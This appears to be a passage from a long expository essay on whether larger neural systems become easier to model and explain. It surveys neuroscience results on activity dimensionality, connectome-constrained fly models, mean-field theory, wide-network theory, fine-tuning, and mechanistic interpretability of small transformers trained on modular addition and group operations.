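In the mid-2010s, neuroscientists typically recorded hundreds of neurons at a time from circuits containing a million to a billion. The number they could record had doubled every 7.4 years since the 1960s, and at that rate they would not be able to record whole circuits for another 100 to 200 years. In *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement*, Gao, Trautmann and colleagues (2017) asked whether we can trust conclusions from such small samples. They found that a few patterns of activity captured much of the variance in nearly all of 20 earlier experiments on monkeys, rodents and insects. In one dataset of 993 neurons, 12 patterns were enough to do this.

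Their explanation is that the tasks were simple. Imagine a monkey that reaches for a target in 600 milliseconds. If its neurons need about 100 milliseconds to change their activity appreciably, the activity can go through only about six distinct patterns during the reach. Now let the monkey reach in any direction around a circle, and suppose the activity changes appreciably only when the direction changes by 90 degrees. That allows four distinct patterns at each moment, or about 24 in all. Gao and colleagues call this product the neural task complexity, or NTC:

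NTC ∝ (duration / time for activity to change) × (range of angles / angle for activity to change)

They proved that the dimension of trial-averaged activity cannot exceed the NTC. The formula for the NTC does not include the number of neurons in the circuit, so recording more neurons during the same simple task eventually stops adding dimensions.

A second result concerns the number of neurons needed to recover the patterns accurately. As Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, give it,

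M ≥ (1/ε) × K × log(NTC)

where M is the number of neurons to record, K is the number of task parameters (two for the reaching monkey, time and angle) and ε is the acceptable fractional error. The logarithm grows slowly. If the NTC rises from 20 to 2,000 and nothing else changes, M increases only about 2.5 times. Recordings from the motor and premotor cortex of monkeys reaching in eight directions matched the predictions of the theory.

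The second result assumes that the activity patterns are randomly oriented, which in practice means that each one involves many neurons. If a pattern existed in just one of a million neurons, a random sample of a thousand would miss it 99.9 percent of the time. *A quantitative model of conserved macroscopic dynamics predicts future motor commands* reports that 15 of the worm's neurons were enough to simulate the overall course of its brain activity, even though the worm's specialised neurons might be expected to break this assumption badly. But the choice of neurons mattered, because only some gave useful predictions on their own.

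Averaging over trials also removes everything that differs from one trial to the next. For single trials, Gao and Ganguli derived another condition. Suppose the activity has K dimensions, and an experimenter records M neurons while presenting P stimuli. If M and P are both much larger than K, and the whole network is much larger than the sample, the experimenter can recover the dimension when

SNR × √(M × P) > K

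SNR is the ratio of signal to noise in one neuron. With K = 20 and an SNR of 0.1, the square root of the number of recorded neurons times the number of stimuli has to exceed 200. Slightly more than 200 neurons and 200 stimuli would be enough, as would 100 neurons and a little over 400 stimuli. An experimenter can therefore make up for recording few neurons by recording for longer, and the requirement again does not depend on the size of the network.

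An experimenter can use these results to decide how much data to collect to describe a population's activity during a given task. This description is not yet a model of the circuit, because it doesn't include synapses and a new task may produce patterns that the old one didn't.

### A million neurons in the mouse cortex

By contrast, Manley, Demas and colleagues (2024) found in *Simultaneous, cortex-wide and cellular-resolution neuronal population dynamics reveal an unbounded scaling* that the dimension kept growing with the number of neurons recorded, with no sign of a limit. They imaged about a million neurons across the mouse cortex. Half of the variance lay in 16 dimensions related to the mouse's behaviour. The rest was spread over a growing number of patterns that extended across the whole cortex and had no immediate connection with behaviour. Alipasha Vaziri, whose laboratory did the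 work, suggests in Rockefeller University's *Innovative microscopy tech answers fundamental questions* that earlier estimates may have been low because researchers could not record enough neurons.

Dahmen, Recanatesi and colleagues (2026), in *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity*, instead found a ceiling in the mouse's visual cortex. They analysed 26 recordings of 125 to 520 neurons in mice that sat or ran in front of a grey screen. To extrapolate to larger numbers, they rewrote the participation ratio in terms of N, the number of neurons:

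D = N / (1 + v² + (N − 1)(m² + s²))

Here v measures how unequal the variances of single neurons are, m is the average covariance between pairs of neurons, and s is the spread of those covariances, all relative to the average variance. For small N, the last term hardly matters and D grows almost in proportion to N. For large N, the last term dominates and D levels off at 1/(m² + s²). For example, with the made-up values v² = 1 and m² + s² = 0.002, D is 108 for 275 neurons, 455 for 10,000, and just under 500 for a million.

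In the real recordings, the projected dimension levelled off by a few thousand neurons, at a value in the hundreds. Dahmen and colleagues checked the method on calcium imaging of the frontal cortex by extrapolating from 275 neurons and comparing the result with recordings of up to 10,000. The prediction was on average within one standard deviation of the true value. The formula also explains older results from small samples. For example, *Stimuli Reduce the Dimensionality of Cortical Activity* (Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera, 2016) reported that the dimension grew linearly with the number of neurons recorded in rats.

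Manley's and Dahmen's results do not conflict as measurements, because the two groups measured different things. As Dahmen and colleagues point out, the participation ratio weights each pattern by its variance, whereas Manley's method counts significant patterns without this weighting. Two such measures can differ widely, as the example of 1,000 neurons shows. If that network is enlarged to a million neurons, all taking part in the ten strong patterns, each strong pattern has a variance of 1,000, while the other 999,990 patterns still have a variance of 0.001 each. The participation ratio is still about 12, but a method sensitive enough to detect every pattern would count a million.

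Gao and Ganguli's theory is compatible with Manley's result because its limit on dimensions applies to activity averaged over repeats of one task. Averaging removes internal activity that is unrelated to the task, so activity in a mouse's cortex could have very many dimensions before averaging and only a few afterward.

The groups differ on how much the weak patterns matter. Manley's 16 dimensions may capture most of what is needed to predict a mouse's movements, but they leave out half of the variance that a brain emulation would need to predict every neuron. An experimenter could test how much the weak patterns matter by disturbing some of them and checking whether the mouse later behaves differently.

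All of these studies changed the number of neurons recorded from one brain. To compare whole networks of different sizes, one can use another result from Dahmen and colleagues:

D / N = (1 − R²)²

R measures how strongly the neurons in a network drive one another, from 0 for no interaction to 1 for the point at which activity becomes unstable. If R stays the same, doubling the number of neurons doubles the dimension, but a larger network can have a lower dimension if its R is higher. A network of 10,000 neurons with R at 0.5 has a dimension of 5,625, whereas one of 100,000 neurons with R at 0.9 has a dimension of 3,610. Dahmen and colleagues estimate that R exceeded 0.8 in 93 percent of the activity states they identified in the visual cortex. The dimension also changed substantially when a mouse went from one state to another, even though its neurons were the same.

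### Repeated cells in the fly's visual system

A modeller can save even more work when a network contains many copies of the same cell. The part of a fly's brain that processes vision consists of columns, one for each of the 700 to 900 facets of the eye, and most columns contain the same types of cell connected in the same way. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) uses this regularity in a model of the circuits that detect motion.

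Their model has 45,669 neurons and 1,513,231 connections but only 734 parameters to fit, or one for about every 2,060 connections. The neurons belong to 64 types, and all cells of a type have the same resting voltage and time constant, which sets how quickly their voltage changes. All connections from one type to another have the same strength per synapse. The number of synapses comes from the connectome, and the signs come from data on transmitters and receptors. The model repeats the same wiring in all 721 columns, so another column would add neurons and connections but no parameters.

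Sharing values among neurons of the same type simplifies a model of the worm much less than a model of the fly. White's group sorted the worm's 302 neurons into 118 classes, an average of fewer than three neurons each, compared with more than 700 per type in the fly model. The worm's small size is a disadvantage here, because almost every neuron a modeller adds needs its own set of values.

Lappalainen and colleagues set the 734 parameters without using recordings of neural activity. They assumed that this part of the brain detects motion and trained the model to do so. They showed video clips to the model's light-sensitive cells and adjusted the parameters until a small added network could read the direction and speed of movement across the image from the model's activity. The added network received only one moment of activity at a time, so it could not detect motion by itself. The added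 network is therefore a less serious problem than the trained network in the digital sphinx.

The researchers trained 50 versions of the model from different starting points and compared the ten best with recordings from 26 earlier studies. Experiments had established whether each of 32 cell types responds more to light getting brighter or darker. The models' median prediction was right for all 32, and the single best model was right for 30. Guessing would have been right for about 16. The models also correctly identified T4 and T5 cells as motion detectors, and predicted that the cells feeding into them are not. They were wrong about some details, including how Tm4 cells respond to brief flashes.

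The team removed parts of the model to find out what made its predictions work. Versions with the correct wiring and signs but random parameters still predicted the preference for brighter or darker light well, but they predicted the direction of motion poorly, so that prediction also needs training. The predictions were just as good when the team merged the four subtypes of T4 into one and did the same for T5. When the team reduced all the cell types to three (excitatory, inhibitory and mixed), the predictions were about as poor as with random parameters.

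They also tested whether a network's activity is easier to reconstruct when each neuron connects to only a few others. They built artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, then tried to reconstruct each network's activity from its wiring and its task, without knowing the connection strengths. When each neuron had 10 percent of the possible connections, the reconstructed and true activity of single neurons had a typical correlation of 0.85. At 80 percent, it fell to 0.38. Adding rough estimates of the connection strengths raised it above 0.9 in both cases. For networks that do the same task, the density of connections and the quality of the wiring map can therefore greatly affect how well activity can be reconstructed.

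The fly's visual system is unusually regular, and the modellers knew its function, but neither condition holds for much of the brain. The model also treats the columns as identical, leaves out electrical synapses and neuromodulators, and covers only one of the tasks these cells perform.

### Using recordings to choose between models

Even with the same wiring and task, the 50 models made different predictions about T4c, a subtype of motion detector that responds to upward motion in real flies. Some predicted a preference for upward motion, some for downward motion, and some predicted no preference. The three groups' average errors on the motion task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, respectively, so the task barely distinguished between them. As in the crab's stomach circuit, different settings gave nearly the same performance.

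However, an experimenter who recorded only T4c could have ruled out the wrong models and also learned about two of its input cells, Mi4 and Mi9. The models that correctly predicted T4c's preferred direction of motion also correctly predicted which changes in light Mi4 and Mi9 prefer. The models in which T4c preferred downward motion had these preferences reversed.

Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied this effect in general in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025). They built a "teacher" network to represent a brain and a "student" network to represent a model of it. The student had the teacher's exact connection weights but not the properties of its individual neurons, such as how strongly each responds to input. When they trained the student to reproduce the teacher's output, its internal activity often still differed from the teacher's.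 Once they also trained it on recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons, it could predict the activity of the rest. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap*, a 2026 paper on models of the cortex, also describes this as a limit on what a wiring diagram alone can determine.

The number of neurons they had to record depended mainly on the dimension of the activity and much less on the size of the network. Suppose ten patterns account for all the activity in a network. Its state at any moment is then described by ten unknown strengths, one for each pattern. Recording ten neurons that take part in the patterns in different ways gives ten equations, which are enough to find the strengths whether the network has a thousand neurons or a million. This calculation requires knowing the patterns, and in this method much of that information comes from the wiring.

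The teacher was an artificial network, and the student had the teacher's exact weights. A real connectome gives only estimates of synaptic strength and contains no peptide signals, so modeling a real brain may require many more recordings. Zanichelli and colleagues also warn that recordings made without disturbing the brain often don't provide enough information to determine a model's parameters.

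### When errors cancel

Large networks can also be more predictable because of averaging. Suppose a neuron adds up N independent inputs, each with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The mean of the sum is Nμ. Variances of independent inputs add, so the variance of the sum is Nσ² and its standard deviation is σ√N. Relative to the mean, the fluctuation is

σ√N / Nμ = (σ/μ) / √N

If each input fluctuates by as much as its own mean, the sum fluctuates by 10 percent with 100 inputs and by 1 percent with 10,000. Likewise, a modeller's independent errors in the strengths of 10,000 synapses mostly cancel in the total, which supports the view that crude models of cells may be good enough in large brains.

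The independence matters more than the number of inputs. If every pair of inputs has a correlation of ρ, the relative fluctuation becomes

(σ/μ) × √((1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N)

With a correlation of 0.01 and σ equal to μ, the average of 10,000 inputs fluctuates by about 10 percent, as much as the average of 100 independent inputs. Adding more inputs hardly helps, because the fluctuation cannot fall below the square root of ρ, which is 10 percent here. If every cell of a type has the same wrong value, as in the fly model, the errors do not cancel at all.

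Mean-field theory uses averaging to replace the many inputs to a neuron with their average, sometimes together with the size of their fluctuations. For a single population of similar neurons, the simplest version is one equation:

r = f(wr + h)

Here r is the average firing rate, w is the total strength of the input a neuron gets from the rest of the population, h is the input from outside, and f converts input into a firing rate. The rate appears on both sides because the neurons affect one another. Suppose they inhibit one another with w = −1, the outside input is 10, and f leaves positive numbers unchanged. Then r = 10 − r, so the average rate is 5. The equation gives the same answer for a thousand neurons as for a million, and it becomes more accurate as the network grows.

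Theorists can predict average rates with one equation per population, and extended versions predict whether the activity is stable and how much it fluctuates. *The spectrum of covariance matrices of randomly connected recurrent neuronal networks* uses a few statistics of a very large random network's connections to derive the full set of pattern variances, and from these the dimension. Gao and Ganguli would count results like these as understanding, because they adopt the physicist Richard Feynman's standard that one understands a theory's equations if one can say something about their solutions without solving them.

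Mean-field methods also help with the search for unknown parameters. In *A data-informed mean-field approach to mapping of cortical parameter landscapes*, Xiao, Lin and Young (2021) applied one to a large model of the macaque visual cortex. They mapped how firing rates depend on seven parameters that existing data hardly constrained, and identified the region where the rates of excitatory and inhibitory neurons match those of real animals. The mean-field calculation takes less computation than simulating the whole network, which would otherwise be necessary for each combination of parameters. With only ten values for each parameter, a full grid would have ten million combinations.

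The average leaves out which neurons connect to which. Swapping any two neurons does not change the equation for r, but in the fly, activating one cell type makes the feeding tube extend, while activating the type next to it may do nothing. A mean-field model with one equation for all excitatory cells and another for all inhibitory cells cannot represent this difference. A modeller could give each type its own equation, but would then need to know the wiring between types, and many types have too few cells for their errors to cancel.

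### Very wide artificial networks

The same reasoning applies to artificial networks with very many neurons in each layer. Programmers set the weights at random before training, so the input to a neuron in a later layer is a sum of many random terms, and its distribution approaches a bell curve as the layers get wider. In the limit of infinite width, a theorist can calculate, without building the network, how its untrained outputs for any two inputs are correlated.

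Arthur Jacot and colleagues extended this to training in 2018, with a theory of what they called the neural tangent kernel. The kernel measures how much an adjustment that changes the output for one input x also changes the output for another input x′:

K(x, x′) = Σ (∂y(x)/∂θ) × (∂y(x′)/∂θ)

The sum runs over all the parameters θ, and y is the network's output. K changes during training in a small network, but it stays fixed in an infinitely wide network with suitably scaled weights, because each weight has to move only a tiny amount. For example, if 100 weights contribute equally to raising the output by 1, each has to contribute 0.01, whereas with 10,000 weights each has to contribute only 0.0001. With K fixed, the equations for training become linear, so theorists can solve them exactly and predict how fast the network learns each part of a task and what it will output for new inputs.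 In this sense an infinitely wide network is easier to model than one with fifty neurons.

But this kind of network does not develop new features, such as a neuron that detects a particular word, and these are what interpretability researchers want to explain. Because each weight barely moves, the responses of individual neurons inside the network barely change either, and the network learns the task by recombining random responses. Theorists have found other ways of scaling the weights that let even an infinitely wide network develop new features, but the solution then depends on the training data in a much more complicated way. No general result about width predicts which attention head in a language model will learn to connect "she" with "Maria", or whether any head will.

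### Fine-tuning in a few directions

In 2020, Armen Aghajanyan, Luke Zettlemoyer and Sonal Gupta published evidence that larger language models are simpler in a different respect. Their paper, *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured how many numbers one has to adjust to fit an already trained model to a new task. Normally all the parameters can change. They restricted the change to

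θ = θ₀ + Pz

where θ₀ holds the original parameters, z is a short list of adjustable numbers, and P is a fixed random rule that turns z into a change to all the parameters. They then looked for the shortest z that reached 90 percent of the performance of ordinary fine-tuning. For RoBERTa, a language model with up to 355 million parameters, about 200 numbers were enough for a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. Among the models they compared, larger ones tended to need fewer numbers.

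Later work confirmed that changing a large network's weights in relatively few independent directions can be enough to adapt it to a new task, but also showed that the number needed depends on the task. Edward Hu and colleagues built on the finding in *LoRA* (2021), which restricts the changes to each weight matrix to a few independent directions. They adapted GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, by training 4.7 million new ones, and roughly matched full fine-tuning on several tasks. Dan Biderman and colleagues tested LoRA on harder tasks in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024). When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on programming and mathematics, LoRA at its usual settings did clearly worse than full fine-tuning, which changed the weights in 10 to 100 times as many independent directions. Neither study directly tested the trend with size that Aghajanyan and colleagues reported.

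The figure of 200 describes the change to the model, and we can learn very little from it about the model itself. The 200 numbers work because the original 355 million parameters already contain most of what the task requires. P also spreads each of the 200 numbers over the whole network, so inspecting them would not reveal how the model compares two sentences. A larger model may therefore be easier to adapt without being easier to explain.

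### Scale-aware interpretability

Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, propose using a more careful form of averaging to explain what trained networks do. This averaging comes from renormalisation, a set of methods physicists use to describe a system at different levels of detail. A physicist might start with a grid of tiny magnets, replace each block of neighbouring magnets with one average magnet, and adjust the strength of the interactions so that the coarser grid still gives the right large-scale results. Repeating this step shows which details still matter at larger scales (the "relevant" ones) and which fade.

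For a neural network, the coarser units might be groups of neurons or features. Greenspan and colleagues give an example from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's activity as a list of features. A small autoencoder may have one feature for scientists, and a larger one may split it into separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. The coarse feature could be enough to explain why the model writes about a laboratory, but not why it names the wrong physicist.

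They also want a limit on how much the discarded details can affect the result. Suppose an analyst replaces thousands of components with ten averages and can prove that this changes the model's score for any next word by at most 0.01. If the leading word is ahead by more than 0.02, the simplified account must give the same word as the full network. An ordinary average doesn't guarantee this, because a detail that almost never matters could still change the output in a rare and dangerous case.

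Greenspan and colleagues propose a research programme and have not yet produced tools that give these guarantees for a working language model. One obstacle is that physicists know which magnets are neighbours, but nobody knows how best to decide which parts of a network are "close" to one another. If an analyst groups the wrong parts, the coarser description could be harder to follow than the original. They suggest several candidates for the scale, including the length of the text and the variance of activity patterns, but expect that the right one has not been discovered yet. They treat width as a setting that helps determine what kind of structure a network learns, not as the scale itself.

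## Small, fully known systems that resisted explanation

Deciding which parts of a network belong together is hard even when there are few parts. A computer chip from the 1970s has a few thousand transistors, and a transformer can add two whole numbers with 512 neurons. Researchers can read and change every component of either system and run exact copies. If size and missing data were the only obstacles, both systems would have been easy to explain.

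### A computer chip studied like a brain

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope, worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, and built a simulation accurate enough to run the original games. A transistor is an electrically controlled switch, so Jonas and Kording counted each change from off to on as a spike. The "behaviours" they studied were Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulated chip started each game and ran it for ten seconds with nobody playing.

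Engineers know what a good explanation of this chip looks like. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and switches on the parts that carry it out, such as the circuit that adds two numbers. That circuit is made of logic gates, each made of a few transistors.

The neuroscience methods did not come close to producing this explanation. In one experiment, the researchers jammed each transistor in the "on" position and checked whether the chip could still draw the first picture of each game. Jamming any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and jamming any one of 1,565 made no difference. Another 186 transistors each stopped only one game when jammed. Each of these does a small general job, such as part of an addition, and would probably matter in other games too, so it would be misleading to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor".

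Some transistors switched most often when the last pixel drawn had a particular brightness, much as cells in the visual cortex respond best to particular stimuli. None of the five examples Jonas and Kording show is directly involved in setting the brightness. The stage of the game probably affected both the switching and the brightness. Average activity in small regions of the chip had rhythms similar to brain waves, but these were by-products of the computation. Most pairs of transistors were only weakly correlated, yet a model that treated transistors as independent failed badly at predicting how many would switch together.

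Some findings were correct but not very informative. One statistical test checked whether activity in one region helped to predict activity in another. It found that the registers, which store numbers, influence the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, but in Pitfall it missed the influence in the other direction. The researchers also reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns. One pattern followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. The six patterns alone don't explain what an instruction is or how the chip adds.

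The chip is an imperfect stand-in for a brain because it has one type of transistor and no randomness, and a small team designed it. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that they used "classic" methods and that newer ones might find more. They think their experiments would have been more informative if they had made the chip repeat a single operation, because starting up a game uses many functions at once. They add that someone who already knew about adding circuits could have looked for one. These are reasons to blame the methods and experiments. Engineering students learn a short explanation of the chip, but these methods did not find it even with complete data on only 3,510 parts.

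### Testing the methods on trained networks

In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) agrees that neuroscientists should test their methods but considers artificial networks better test cases than a chip. Like brains, they combine many weighted inputs in parallel and acquire their abilities through learning. She counts it as an advantage that nobody knows in advance how a trained network does its task, because an investigator who knows the answer may unintentionally steer the analysis towards it and credit the method. Tests on neatly designed systems also favour methods that find neat explanations.

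When there is no known answer to check an explanation against, it has to be tested with a new experiment. Lindsay gives the example of a network trained to recognise handwritten digits despite noise in the images. An analyst uses a version of principal component analysis to separate activity patterns that reflect the digit from those that reflect the noise. If the separation is real, removing the noise patterns should make the network better at recognising digits.

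She proposes four grades for the outcome, from lowest to highest: the analysis gives nothing interpretable, it gives an intuition too vague to act on, it suggests a definite experiment, or that experiment confirms the result. Researchers would choose the methods and networks in advance and report every outcome, including failures. The claim "this transistor is specific to Donkey Kong" would reach the third grade, because it predicts that other games will run without the transistor, but it would probably not reach the fourth.

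Lindsay cites studies of artificial networks in which highly selective neurons mattered less for performance than neuroscientists have commonly assumed. In some cases, strong selectivity was associated with worse performance.

An explanation can earn her top grade and still be incomplete, because experiments test only some of what it implies. This happened with one of the best-studied artificial networks.

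### Addition on a circle

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 7 + 8 = 3. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to do this on a 113-hour clock. The network had four attention heads, 512 neurons and roughly 227,000 parameters in total, for a task with only 12,769 possible pairs of numbers to add. They trained it on 30 percent of these pairs.

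They found that the network places each number on a circle and adds angles. Its starting list of numbers for the input a contains cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency, which sets how many times the numbers 0 to 112 wind around the circle. The attention heads and neurons then combine the two inputs using the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

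sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Finally, the network gives each possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

This is largest, at 1, when c is the right answer.

On the 12-hour clock with k = 1, each hour is 30 degrees, so 7 is at 210 degrees and 8 is at 240. The identities give a cosine of 0.433 − 0.433 = 0 and a sine of 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, which is 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock. The correct answer, 3, scores 1, but the wrong answer 4 scores cos(30°), or 0.87, which is close. Adding a second frequency, k = 5, widens the gap. The answer 3 scores 1 again, for a total of 2, while 4 scores −0.87, for a total of 0. The highest total for any wrong answer is 1.

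The 113-hour network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Nanda and colleagues explained 95 percent of the variance in its scores with one cosine term per frequency. Removing any of these frequencies from the scores sharply increased the network's error, while removing everything else reduced it by 70 percent. Replacing the activity of 433 neurons with formulas based on single frequencies left accuracy unchanged. A few lines of trigonometry therefore predicted the effects of several large changes to the network.

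The network's mechanism also began to change during training long before its test scores showed any improvement. The network soon got all its training sums right by memorising them, but it started to do well on new sums only after about 10,000 passes through the data. The researchers tracked the five frequencies and found that the circular method had begun to form after about 1,400 passes. The memorised answers faded later, helped by a training rule that penalises large weights.

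### Two algorithms or one

Also in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that a small change in design led similar networks to a different algorithm. They called the method of adding angles the Clock. When they fixed the attention heads so that they gave every position equal weight, the network seemed to add the two points on the circle directly, a method they called the Pizza:

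(cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb) = 2cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The direction of the result depends on a + b, which the network has to compute, and its length depends on how far apart a and b are. On the 12-hour clock, 2 and 8 lie opposite each other when k = 1, so their vectors add to zero and that frequency gives no information about a + b. The network has to use another frequency, such as k = 2, where both numbers fall on the same point and the vector sum has its greatest possible length.

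Some networks seemed to contain both algorithms. If tiny networks could learn different methods from the same data, explaining one network might not help much in explaining the next. A language model might also use many methods for a single task.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that the networks differ in this way in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They downloaded two of Zhong's trained networks, one supposed to use the Clock and the other the Pizza, and examined the signals going into neurons that shared a frequency. Two patterns explained more than 99 percent of the variance in both networks, and the signals filled the disc that the Pizza formula predicts. In a comparison of hundreds of networks, the two designs gave almost indistinguishable results. A different design, which keeps the two inputs separate at first, needed four patterns. The researchers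 conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in these networks.

That conclusion applies to the signals entering the first layer of neurons. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, found that neurons in later layers of deeper transformers do use terms that depend on a + b, as the Clock requires. Nanda's formula for the final scores also still holds. The correction is to how the network computes those scores, which the original ablations had not settled. Each neuron in the first layer receives one wave that depends on a plus another that depends on b, and the products in the trigonometric identities appear only after the neuron's non-linear function.

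McCracken and colleagues describe all these networks as following a single, more general procedure based on the Chinese remainder theorem. Suppose a number between 0 and 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The numbers 3, 10, 17 and so on meet the first condition, and 10, 23, 36 and so on meet the second. Only 10 meets both. In the networks, neurons of each frequency respond to a different set of candidate answers, and combining the frequencies makes one answer stand out. The sets overlap imperfectly because 113 is prime, so the researchers call the procedure an approximate version of the theorem.

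They also calculated how many frequencies are enough. If a network picks m frequencies at random for a clock with n hours, the right answer beats every wrong one by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, when

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

With ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, six frequencies are enough for 113 hours and eleven are enough for 113,000, so the number of frequencies in the explanation grows much more slowly than the number of hours in the task.

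### What extra neurons do to the explanation

Wider networks were easier to describe. In narrow networks, some neurons mixed a second frequency into their main one. As McCracken and colleagues added neurons to each layer, these mixtures became rarer and a single wave described each neuron better.

Adding layers could also shorten the description. A network with one hidden layer and a fixed code for each number used about half as many frequencies as the clock has hours. With another layer, or a learned code for each number, it used only a handful. The researchers don't know why, or how many neurons each frequency needs.

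In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain why having many neurons helps. They trained a network with 512 neurons to add on a 23-hour clock. Each neuron settled on one of 11 frequencies, with its input wave shifted along the circle by a phase φ and its output wave shifted by 2φ. Neurons that shared a frequency had phases spread evenly around the circle.

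The effect is easiest to calculate for neurons that square their input, a simplification He and colleagues use in their theory. One neuron contributes

[cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ)]² × cos(wc + 2φ)

to the score for c. Most of this depends on φ and is useless for addition. Averaged over evenly spread phases, the useless part cancels and leaves

½cos(w(a + b − c)) + ¼cos(w(2a − c)) + ¼cos(w(2b − c))

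With all 11 frequencies and the inputs 7 and 8, the right answer, 15, scores 5.25. The answers 14 and 16, which are twice 7 and twice 8, score 2.375 each, and every other answer scores −0.5. Someone who knows this formula can predict which mistakes the network is most likely to make when damaged. No single neuron gives a clear answer, so an analyst who examined only one neuron would find the network harder to understand than an analyst who examined the whole group.

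These networks have far more neurons than their task requires, and the task stayed the same as they grew. A language model usually learns more as it grows, so it may not become simpler in this way.

The analyst's choice of mathematics can also make a network hard to explain. Networks that learned to multiply on a clock seemed to need nearly all frequencies, and researchers took this as evidence of a messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a workshop paper, attributes the apparent complexity to a method of analysis suited to addition. On a 7-hour clock, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. For instance, 2 = 3² and 4 = 3⁴, since 9 and 81 leave remainders of 2 and 4 when divided by 7. Multiplying 2 by 4 then means adding the exponents, which gives 3⁶, or 1. When the analyst lists the numbers by exponent, only a few frequencies remain, and the same network, with no change in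 size, again turns out to be adding on a circle.

### Networks that combine shuffles

Modular addition is an example of a mathematical group, a set of operations that one can combine and undo. The 120 possible shuffles of five cards form another group. Given two shuffles, the network has to output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing them one after the other.

Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda proposed a general algorithm for such tasks in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023). In this account, the network represents each shuffle as a matrix, a square table of numbers, chosen so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining two shuffles. It scores each possible answer c by

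trace(ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)⁻¹)

where ρ(a) is the matrix for a and the trace is the sum of the numbers on the diagonal. The score is highest when c is the single shuffle that has the same effect as a and b combined. If the matrices are rotations of a circle, the formula becomes 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so Nanda's algorithm for addition is a special case.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, a 2024 paper by Dashiell Stander and colleagues, explains the same kind of network differently. Suppose one shuffle moves the second card to fourth place, and the next moves whatever is in fourth place to the top. The combined shuffle must then move the second card to the top. Only 24 of the 120 shuffles do this, so a neuron that detects this pair of moves can rule out the other 96. Mathematicians call such a set of 24 a coset. Stander's team found neurons organised around cosets of various kinds. McCracken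 and colleagues think this refutes the claim that the matrix account is universal. They treat their own procedure for addition as a looser form of the coset method, but have not tested it on the many other kinds of groups.

A good statistical fit could not easily settle the dispute, because both explanations could match many of the same measurements. Any quantity that is constant within each coset can also be written in terms of the matrices. Researchers needed a test of how much of the network's performance an explanation accounts for.

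### Explanations turned into proofs

Jason Gross and colleagues provided such a test in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using very small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. With 64 possible numbers in each of four positions, there are 16,777,216 inputs. Running every input proves how accurate the network is, but that proof is long and requires no understanding of how the network works.

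An explanation of how a network works allows a shorter proof of its accuracy. Suppose the attention head gives most weight to the largest number and the rest of the network copies that number to the output. A program can use the weights to check how much attention the largest number gets in the worst case, and then whether this is always enough for the network to output that number. Each check covers many inputs at once, so the program doesn't have to run every input. If the explanation is wrong or leaves out too much, the proof guarantees only a low accuracy.

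Gross's team wrote 102 versions of such proofs and applied them to networks trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism and usually guaranteed less. Among proofs of similar length, those based on a more faithful explanation gave stronger guarantees. So proof length and the strength of the guarantee together measure how much an explanation compresses the network and how much it leaves out.

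The main obstacle was small leftover errors with no pattern. A proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they all have the same sign. A hundred errors of up to 0.01 can add up to 1, but they would typically total about 0.1 if they were independent and had random signs. With 10,000 errors, the worst case is 100 and the typical total is about 1. In a larger network, averaging can make ordinary behaviour more predictable while a guarantee about every input gets harder to prove.

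Wilson Wu and colleagues then applied the method to networks that combine shuffles, in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024). They could not get a useful guarantee from either the matrix account or the coset account alone. Their description drew on both and added structure the earlier work had missed. For shuffles of five cards, they used it to prove at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks they trained. This is strong evidence that the earlier explanations were incomplete. For the other 55 percent, either the new explanation is also incomplete or the proof sets too low a bound on accuracy.

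### Whether a short description exists

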